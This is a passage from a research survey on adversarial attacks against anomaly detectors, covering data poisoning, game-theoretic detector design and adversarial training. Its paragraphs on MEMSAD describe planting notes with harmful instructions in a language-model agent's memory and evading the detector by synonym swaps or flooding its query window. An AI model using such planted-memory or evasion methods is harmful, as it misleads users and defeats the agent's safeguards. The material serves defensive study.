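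Removing the new point's nearest neighbour looks safer, because a planted point would tend to replace another planted point. For each training point, the attacker finds the best position that is closer to that point than to any other, then uses whichever of these positions moves the centre most. In simulations with a window of 100 points, the attacker's progress was again linear, and faster with more features. The detector was about as hard to move as one with unlimited memory when there were few features, but easier to move than one that removes an average point when there were many. In many dimensions, even the nearest neighbour can be far away, possibly on the other side of the centre, and replacing such a point moves the centre further than replacing an average one.

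### When honest traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Suppose instead that each new observation comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ (not the $\nu$ of the one-class support vector machine) and is otherwise honest. Honest observations average $c_0$, and for now the detector accepts all of them. An attack point moves the centre forward by $1/n$ radii, and an honest one pulls it back by $D_i/n$ on average. The expected displacement is therefore

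$$\mathbb{E}[D_i]=\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\Big)^{i}\right)\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\ \le\ \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The limit is the point where the pushes and pulls balance. It is 0.05 radii if the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, 0.25 at 20% and a full radius at 50%. Random variation around the expected value vanishes as the window grows, so with a large window, an attack that needs more displacement than the limit fails however long it continues. A larger window also slows the attack but does not lower the limit.

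The ratio $\nu/(1-\nu)$ is the number of attack points per honest observation. To move the centre by 0.18 radii, the attacker must therefore keep sending 18 requests for every 100 honest ones. This is easier on a quiet internal server than on a busy public site, where it takes many more requests.

The assumption that the detector accepts all honest data fails once the sphere has moved. Honest points on the far side then fall outside it, stop pulling the centre back and become false alarms. Kloft and Laskov propose using this as a warning: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\delta$, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. At most a share $\delta$ of honest points can then be missing. In the worst case each of them would have pulled the centre back by a full radius, so the pushes and pulls balance when

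$$\nu+(1-\nu)\,\delta=(1-\nu)(1-\delta)\,D,$$

which gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[D_i]\le\frac{\nu+\delta(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\delta)} .$$

With $\nu=0.05$ and $\delta=0.005$, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. The proof also requires honest data to be symmetric about the original centre along the direction of the attack.

Both bounds assume that honest behaviour does not drift, although drift is the reason for retraining. If honest traffic itself shifts 0.1 radii towards the planned attack, an attacker who needs a shift of 0.179 radii has to cause only the remaining 0.079. The share of traffic the attacker must supply then falls from 15.2% to 7.3%.

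### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and used a random sample of 2,950. For attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector represented each request by how often each three-byte sequence occurred in it.

An attacker cannot produce a request for every point in this feature space. Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal attack points by joining pieces of real requests, and proposed hiding the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. Partly because of these approximations, the attack progressed only about half as fast as the formula $i/n$ predicts. Even so, an attacker in full control of the new data had to replace only 2% to 35% of a 250-request window, or about 5 to 88 requests, before a detector using the nearest-neighbour rule accepted the exploit.

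They then computed the share of traffic that each exploit would require if the rest were honest. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere, so the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations agreed with these figures at both ends of the range:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Failed at | Succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin (nearest) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
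| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (furthest) | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

A further test measured how much poisoning raised the false-alarm rate and suggested 0.5% as a workable limit. This limit is harder to apply in practice, because the researchers knew which requests were honest, whereas an operator sees only alarms. If the operator counts every alarm toward the limit, an attacker can stop the detector from learning by sending junk, a type of attack that Kloft and Laskov leave out. They suggest holding back new data, for instance for 24 hours, until the estimated false-alarm rate is reliable, but this gives the operator more data without separating false alarms from attacks.

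### A best attack without an equilibrium

Only the attacker optimises in this analysis. The defender has no cost function, and its window, radius and update rule are fixed. The results therefore describe the attacker's best reply to one particular way of learning. That reply is proved optimal over a whole campaign only for some update rules. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the attacker picks the best next step without looking further ahead.

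*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes such attacks in terms of control theory. The current model is the state of a system, each planted example is an input, and the learner's update rule determines the next state. The attacker looks for the sequence of inputs that brings the system to a chosen state with the least effort. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) applies this approach to an attacker who observes the effect of earlier planted examples before deciding what to send next.

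This would become a game if the defender chose the update rule knowing how the attacker would respond. Doubling the window halves the speed of an attack by someone who controls all the new data, but it also halves the speed at which the detector follows legitimate changes in the data. In equilibrium, the defender would choose a rule that balances these two effects. The defender would commit to the rule first, the attacker would then poison the data, and the detector would train on it automatically, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The bounds above give the attacker's response, but the analysis still lacks the defender's choice of rule.

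### A projection that the attacker cannot see

*Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2018) gives the defender a choice hidden from the attacker. The attacker moves anomalies in the training data towards the normal data. Because the one-class support vector machine treats all its training data as normal, its boundary moves towards the origin, and it later classifies real anomalies as normal.

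Before training, the defender replaces the original features with $r$ new ones,

$$\cos(x^\top a_j+b_j),\qquad j=1,\dots,r,$$

where the entries of $a_j$ are standard normal random numbers and $b_j$ is a random angle. The attacker does not know the draw and has to work with the original features. A change that would move the boundary a long way under one draw may do little under another. Some draws also mix normal data with anomalies, so Weerasinghe and colleagues propose choosing one that packs the training data tightly and separates them well from the origin.

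This resembles a mixed strategy but is not an equilibrium. The defender does not choose the distribution of the draws in response to the attacker, and the attacker does not look for the data that would do the most harm on average over the draws.

The theoretical result concerns the weight vector $w$. The distance from the boundary to the origin is the offset divided by $\|w\|$, so a long weight vector means a narrow margin. The defender can measure only $w_{\text{pois}}$, the weights learned from data that may contain poison, and would like to know about $w_{\text{clean}}$, the weights that clean data would have given. For small distortions, the theorem states that

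$$\|w_{\text{clean}}\|\le\|w_{\text{pois}}\|+\tfrac32\sqrt r .$$

The proof splits each cosine into a part that depends on the clean data and a part that depends on the distortion, then bounds the distortion's effect. Weerasinghe and colleagues checked the bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 5% of the training points distorted.

| New features $r$ | Measured $\lVert w_{\text{clean}}\rVert$ | Bound |
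|---|---|---|
| 210 | 1,969 | 2,095 |
| 393 | 2,734 | 2,908 |

The measured lengths do not test the theorem as stated, although they are about 94% of the bound in both cases, which makes it look tight. The proof assumes that $w$ is a weighted average of the transformed training points. Each of those points has $r$ entries between −1 and 1, so $\|w_{\text{clean}}\|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt r$, which is about 14.5 for 210 features. The measured lengths are more than a hundred times too large for this scale. On this scale, the term $\frac32\sqrt r$ alone exceeds the length of any possible weight vector, so the inequality holds whatever the attacker does.

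The 2018 paper also gives no detection rates, so it does not show whether hiding the projection catches more attacks. The idea is still plausible because, as with the secret classifiers in earlier sections, the attacker has to prepare for many possible detectors at once.

### Which detectors suffer most from contamination

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured detection performance without using a game-theoretic model in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed and added recorded attacks to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean set. The table shows the F-measure on clean data and the largest drop in any test, averaged over three runs.

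| Detector | Clean F-measure | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Randomly chosen attacks amounting to 1% of the training data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335. This detector scores each observation by its distance to the fifth-nearest training point, so about five recorded attacks of one kind can make similar attacks look normal. Methods that summarise all the data change less, which fits Kloft and Laskov's result that 1% of the traffic can move a centroid by only about 0.01 radii.

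The attacker in this benchmark does not optimise anything, so stability here does not prove security. Ozbek and colleagues also set each detector's threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, which a one-class defender would not have. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) had already studied deliberate poisoning of network detectors based on principal component analysis in *Antidote*, and developed a defence against it.

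### Poisoning as a sequential or repeated game

Much of the work that treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game concerns supervised learning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) has the attacker move first and notes that the order can be reversed, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) deals with an attacker who changes labels, which one-class training data do not have. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) is closer to anomaly detection, since it studies algorithms that find groups in a network without labelled examples. Its attacker also moves first, anticipating how the defender will then strengthen the algorithm.

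Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, model a contest over many rounds, in each of which a collector gathers data and discards values beyond a threshold while an attacker adds false values. Heavier trimming removes more poison but also more honest data. Suppose that strong poisoning does 10 units of damage and mild poisoning does 1. Heavy trimming stops all poison but loses honest data worth 6, while light trimming stops none and loses honest data worth 0.5. Each cell gives the collector's payoff and then the attacker's.

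| | Mild poisoning | Strong poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Light trimming | −1.5, 1 | −10.5, 10 |
| Heavy trimming | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

If the game lasts one round, the only equilibrium without randomisation is heavy trimming against strong poisoning, although both players would prefer light trimming and mild poisoning. If it continues indefinitely, the collector can trim lightly and threaten to trim heavily for good once the data get too bad. Let $g$ be the attacker's gain per round from cheating, $s$ the part of it that an attacker gives up by holding back, $\beta$ the weight of the next round relative to the present one, and $q$ the chance that cheating goes unnoticed. The attacker holds back if

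$$\frac{g-s}{1-\beta}>\frac{g}{1-\beta q},\qquad\text{or}\qquad s<\frac{\beta(1-q)}{1-\beta q}\,g .$$

With $\beta=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the attacker accepts any sacrifice below 82% of the gain. Such a high $\beta$ fits an attacker who wants to distort statistics year after year. An intruder who needs the detector to fail only once has $\beta=0$ and makes no such sacrifice.

Noise in the data can trigger the permanent punishment by accident, so Fu and colleagues also propose an elastic rule that adjusts the threshold in proportion to the last round's poisoning. To analyse this rule, they adopt the principle of least action from physics as an axiom. They conclude that the players' gains oscillate, but they derive this from the axiom and not from what would be best for each player.

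In their tests, $k$-means clustering worked best without trimming when there was little poison. When there was a lot, their rules clearly did better than fixed thresholds. With a support vector machine and a poison ratio of 0.4, the differences were small: accuracy was 95.5% without a defence, 94.9% and 95.1% with fixed thresholds, and between 95.6% and 96.1% with their rules.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses an anomaly detector to protect the notes that some agents built on language models save from earlier sessions. These agents retrieve the notes most similar to the current query, so an attacker can plant a note containing harmful instructions for the agent to retrieve. The detector compares each new note with recent queries and rejects it if the similarity is unusually high. In Gowda's Stackelberg game, the defender commits to the rejection threshold before the attacker writes the notes.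 A planted note has to resemble the queries it targets, so gradually changing its numerical representation to escape the detector also makes retrieval less likely.

Combinations of defences caught every planted note in the main tests without false alarms, but attackers could evade detection by substituting synonyms, which change the wording in jumps rather than gradually. The guarantee also assumes that recent queries are honest, and Gowda notes that a colluding user can break it. The detector's threshold depends on a rolling window of those queries, so anyone who can send enough queries can replace the data in it.

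## Tests of anomaly detectors trained against simulated attackers

Several researchers have built anomaly detectors that anticipate an attacker's response, then tested these detectors by attacking them. A detector that does well may be close to an equilibrium, or it may only have faced a weak attack. To find out which is true, one has to compare the attacker assumed in training with the attacker used in the test.

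### Clusters that leave room for imitation

Anindya and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection Using Centroid-based Clustering*, extend the centroid detector to several centres. Their detector groups normal network traffic into clusters and flags an observation that lies further than $\theta$ from every centre. The attacker starts from an attack $x$ and looks for the cheapest disguise $x'$:

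$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-c_i\|\le\theta\ \text{for some centre } i,\qquad |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon_j\ \text{for every feature } j .$$

The limit $\varepsilon_j$ is the defender's estimate of how far feature $j$ can change before the attack stops working. The problem is convex for any one centre, so the attacker can solve it for each centre and keep the solution with the lowest objective value.

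The defender responds by choosing the number of clusters and $\theta$ to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks. An attack counts as missed if any permitted disguise would get through. Suppose there is one centre at 0 and an attack at 1.2 that can move by 0.25. A threshold of 1 catches the original attack but not its disguise at 0.95. To catch both, the defender must lower the threshold below 0.95 and accept more false alarms. This choice depends on whether such a disguise exists, regardless of the attacker's penalty for using it.

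This is a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits first. Anindya and Kantarcioglu do not prove that an equilibrium exists or is unique. In their tests the defender picks from 260 combinations of cluster number and threshold, so at least one must be best, but several could tie.

The experiment used KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of simulated traffic on a US Air Force network that includes 38 types of attack. The detector learned its clusters from 349,445 normal records. It also used another 10,000 normal records and 10,000 labelled attacks to choose the threshold and the number of clusters, so it is not strictly a one-class detector. The modelled attacker could change numeric features by 5%, 15% or 25% of their range, but not categories such as the network protocol.

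Unlike the attacker simulated in training, the attacker in the test is not bound by the limits $\varepsilon_j$. It knows 50 or 100 observations that the detector accepts, picks the one nearest to its attack and moves all the attack's numeric features some fraction of the way towards that observation. The table shows the share of records that each detector classified correctly when the attacker knew 50 accepted observations.

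| Fraction of the way moved | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustering | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Prepared for changes of 5% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prepared for changes of 15% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

About half the test records were attacks, so the ordinary detector's accuracy of 0.52 means it caught at most a tenth of them. The detector prepared for changes of 15% still caught at least nine tenths when the attacker moved 0.8 of the way. Preparing for an attacker did not reduce accuracy on unaltered attacks. With a second clustering method, preparing for changes of 5% made no difference at any attack strength.

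The ordinary detector's accuracy at 0.8 was higher when the attacker knew 100 accepted observations (0.81) than when it knew 50 (0.52), although knowing more should help an attacker. A likely reason is that this attacker always moves towards the nearest accepted observation, which is closer to the original attack and further from the centre of a cluster when the attacker knows more of them. The test attacker is therefore not playing a best reply, and a better attacker could lower accuracy more than the table shows.

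### Adding best replies one at a time

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) set out to compute a mixed Nash equilibrium of a game between an attacker who fakes traffic delays and a defender who tries to detect the attack. Navigation apps choose routes from reported travel times, so fake delays can send cars onto slower roads. The defender sees the recent reported times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm, which stops an attack in progress. The attacker tries to maximise total travel time, while the defender tries to minimise the sum of total travel time and a fixed penalty for each false alarm.

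A strategy in this game is a neural network, so nobody can list all the strategies and solve the game directly. The double oracle algorithm builds up a list as it goes:

1. Give each player a short list of strategies. Here the lists contain only "never attack" and "never raise an alarm".
2. Work out the payoffs for every pair of listed strategies and compute a mixed equilibrium of this small game with a linear program.
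3. For each player, search all possible strategies for the best reply to the opponent's current mixture, and add it to that player's list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither player can find a reply that improves on its current mixture.

For example, in the game of links and attachments from the first section, suppose the defender's list starts with only "scan links" and the attacker's with only "attack by link". The attacker's best reply is to use an attachment, so the algorithm adds "attack by attachment" to the attacker's list. In the next round, the defender's best reply is to scan attachments, which completes both lists, and step 2 then gives the mixed equilibrium found earlier. In a large game, the algorithm may stop long before the lists are complete.

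The algorithm converges to an equilibrium if the best replies in step 3 are exact. Eghtesad and colleagues search for these replies with reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, and they acknowledge that convergence is then no longer guaranteed. They report that in practice the algorithm settled within a few rounds. They do not discuss whether the equilibrium is unique, which would not matter in a zero-sum game.

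They argue that their game is equivalent to a zero-sum game because the false-alarm cost depends only on the defender. The cost did depend only on the defender in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, where false alarms came from normal users. Here an alarm counts as false only if no attack is under way, so the cost also depends on the attacker. A reduced version of the game shows that this matters. Let total travel time be 10 normally and 14 if the defender misses an attack, and let a false alarm cost 1. Each cell gives the defender's cost and then the attacker's gain.

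| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10, 10 | 11, 10 |
| No alarm | 14, 14 | 10, 10 |

In every equilibrium of this game, the defender always raises the alarm, because the attacker would exploit any chance that it did not. In the zero-sum version, the attacker also gains from false alarms, and the defender raises the alarm only 80% of the time. That strategy limits the defender's loss to 10.8 whatever the attacker does, but it is not an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

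The tests used simulated traffic on a road network modelled on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and on two smaller artificial networks. Against the attacker trained by the algorithm, the detector limited the increase in total travel time to 38% in Sioux Falls and to 35% and 24% on the artificial networks. The comparison detector fitted a multivariate normal distribution to normal travel times and flagged unlikely sequences, a form of low-density rejection. Eghtesad and colleagues report that their detector did 14% better than the best alternative in Sioux Falls, and 4% and 34% better on the artificial networks.

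The detector was also tested against two attacks that were not used in training. One spreads false delays over roads in proportion to the number of cars heading for them, and the other adds random delays in one part of the network. The detector withstood both, but they were weaker than the trained attacker, which was 11% to 22% more effective than the better of the two. All the attacks in training were simulated, and the defender received feedback from the simulator on whether each alarm was false.

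### The best threshold for stored notes

Gowda's detector for planted notes, described in the previous section, sets its threshold $\kappa$ standard deviations above the average similarity between harmless notes and recent queries. Gowda states that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium if the defender must choose $\kappa$ from a closed, bounded interval. In the proof, Gowda argues that the attacker always has a best reply, and that some $\kappa$ in the interval therefore minimises the success of that reply. The proof does not cover whether the equilibrium is unique.

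The proof leaves out the false-alarm cost, which the definition of the game includes. Without that cost, the strictest threshold is always best, so existence is obvious. The last step also relies on the defender's objective being upper semicontinuous, which guarantees a maximum on such an interval but not a minimum.

When the defender's loss includes false alarms, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose that only one planted note would work, with a similarity of 0.8, and that the similarities of harmless notes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The detector rejects notes whose similarity is strictly above its threshold $t$. If $t$ is below 0.8, the detector stops the planted note and the defender's loss is just the false-alarm rate, $1-t$. If $t$ is 0.8 or more, the planted note gets in and adds 1 to the loss. The defender therefore wants a threshold as close to 0.8 as possible without reaching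 it, so no threshold is best.

In this example, a best threshold would exist if the defender also rejected notes exactly at the threshold. One also exists if there are finitely many possible notes and the defender measures false alarms on a finite sample, because the cost then takes only finitely many values. A range of thresholds will usually achieve the minimum, so the equilibrium is not unique.

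The detector learns only from harmless notes, 50 in the main tests. Used alone, it caught 40% of notes that an attacker had planted through ordinary queries and 20% of notes planted in a single interaction, without false alarms. In Gowda's synonym test, the attacker also knew the threshold. After about four or five replacements per note, 80% to 100% of the notes escaped detection, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. This attacker adapts to the particular detector it faces, unlike the one in the clustering study.

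### Deep detectors trained on worst-case changes

For neural networks, the usual way to prepare for an attacker is adversarial training. The defender chooses the network's weights $w$ to do well on the worst small change to each training example:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|v_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+v_i),y_i\big).$$

The change $v_i$ may alter each pixel of an image by at most $\varepsilon$. This is a zero-sum game in which the attacker moves second and a hard limit replaces the transformation cost. Training approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss and then returns to the permitted range.

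The loss requires labelled anomalies, so two groups make their own from normal images, much like the invented second class in an earlier section. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) introduces COBRA, which distorts normal photographs, for example by rotating, blurring or cutting them, and discards results that a separate model still classifies as normal. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) distorts only a patch of the main object, so that the network can also learn where the damage is. Both papers describe training as a min–max problem, but neither proves that an equilibrium exists or is unique. The networks' loss functions are not convex, so the conditions for a unique equilibrium do not apply.

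The table gives results on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial objects and surfaces. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Random guessing gives 50%. ReContrast and GLASS are ordinary detectors, and ZARND is an earlier method with adversarial training.

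| Detector | Largest change per pixel | Score on clean images | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReContrast | 2/255 | 99.5 | 6.1 |
| ZARND | 2/255 | 71.6 | 30.1 |
| COBRA | 2/255 | 89.1 | 75.1 |
| GLASS | 8/255 | 99.9 | 6.7 |
| GLASS with adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| ZARND | 8/255 | 71.6 | 11.0 |
| PatchGuard | 8/255 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

Scores can fall far below 50% because the attacker in these tests makes normal images look anomalous as well as hiding anomalies. In the one-class games of earlier sections, the normal data stay fixed. An intruder who can alter only its own activity would therefore lower scores less than the attacker in these tests.

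COBRA depends heavily on its synthetic anomalies. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed them, its scores on MVTec AD fell to 57.6 on clean images and 10.8 under attack. Including attacks in training lowered COBRA's average score on clean images across ten datasets from 90.7 to 84.1.

Both groups trained against ten steps of PGD and tested against a thousand. They also tested against other search methods, such as AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Across these tests, scores on MVTec AD ranged from 74.8 to 83.4 for COBRA and from 69.2 to 74.8 for PatchGuard, so a thousand steps of PGD came close to the strongest attack but did not always match it. These attacks search in different ways, but all limit the size of the change, and the results depend greatly on that limit. ZARND's score fell from 30.1 to 11.0 when the attacker could change each pixel by four times as much.

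Robustness may not carry over to other images either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, *RODEO* (2025) reports a score of 87.4 on clean images and 70.2 under a thousand steps of PGD. When Nafez and colleagues tested the same method on MVTec AD, it scored 61.5 on clean images and 4.9 on images changed by up to 8/255. Results can also vary within a single study. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which tests detectors that learn from few images, reports that a 20-step attack lowered the score from 98.3 to 88.6 in one case and from 80.9 to 34.8 in another.

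### Chosen attacks and best replies

These tests arguably show robustness only to the chosen attacks, which does not establish equilibrium behaviour. Let $m(w,a)$ be the miss rate of detector $w$ against attack $a$. A test measures this rate for the attacks that the researchers tried, but the attacker's best reply maximizes it over all $a$, so the worst-case miss rate is at least as high as any rate measured. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker must be playing a best reply and the defender must be unable to gain by changing $w$. When each player's problem is convex, researchers can check both conditions with the function $G$ from the section on Nash logistic regression. For neural networks, a failed search for a better attack does not prove that none exists.

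The attack used against COBRA on carpet images was not a best reply. COBRA scored 60.7 on clean images and 84.9 under attack, so the attacker would have done better by leaving the images alone. If the carpet score under attack were 60.7, the average over all fifteen categories would be 73.5 instead of 75.1, and a stronger attack could lower it further. The attack also raised COBRA's score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 92.8 to 96.4.

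The objection applies more strongly to *ROAST*, a medical study by Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026). Its detectors check patients' readings before a neural network uses them to predict values such as blood glucose. They are trained on normal readings from the patients whose data an attack distorts least, together with simulated attacks on those same patients. Compared with training on all patients' normal data, this raised the share of attacks caught by 16.2% on average against an attacker with limited knowledge of the prediction network and by 3.93% against one with full knowledge.

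Elnawawy and colleagues also used one attack to select patients and another to test the detectors. The detectors caught 71% of attacks on average, compared with 73% when both attacks were the same. Against PGD, however, they caught 62%, less than the 65% caught by detectors trained on all patients with simulated attacks included. In every test, as the researchers point out, the attacker tries to fool the prediction network without trying to avoid the detector. The study therefore measures transfer between attacks but doesn't test the detectors against an attacker who adapts to them.

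False alarms are a further problem. The researchers set the detectors to treat half of their training data as anomalous, even when all of it was normal. In one test of the one-class support vector machine, only about 54% of alarms were real attacks, with or without the new training method. A defender with a false-alarm limit of 5% would need a much stricter threshold, and the gains might be different there.

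Supervised detectors have a similar weakness. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, reports that adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks from 0.56 to 0.25, but that the benefit varied between attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns more generally that protection may weaken when the attack differs from the one used in training.

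| Study | Solution concept | Existence or uniqueness | Attacks used to build the detector | Attacker in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anindya and Kantarcioglu | Stackelberg | No proof | Labelled attacks, to set two parameters | Moves towards the nearest accepted observation |
| Eghtesad and colleagues | Mixed Nash | No proof for approximate replies | Simulated attacks | Trained attacker and two simpler ones |
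| Gowda | Stackelberg | Existence claimed, with gaps in the proof | None | Knows the threshold and swaps synonyms |
| Mirzaei and colleagues, Nafez and colleagues | Worst case | No proof | Synthetic anomalies | Same kind of change, longer search |
| Elnawawy and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Simulated attacks | Ignores the detector |

The tests are useful despite this objection, because a successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable even if a better attack exists. ReContrast scored 6.1, so it clearly fails under small changes. COBRA scored 75.1, but this means only that several strong searches did not break it. A defender who commits first also needs to withstand only the attacker's reply, so an attack designed for the finished detector is an appropriate test. Gowda's synonym test used such an attack, as did the DNS test, which searched for the best attack on each detector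 separately.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game against an unlimited attacker showed that an equilibrium is not valuable in itself. A more useful test for an operator is to freeze the detector, train new attackers against it with several search methods, and report the highest miss rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate.
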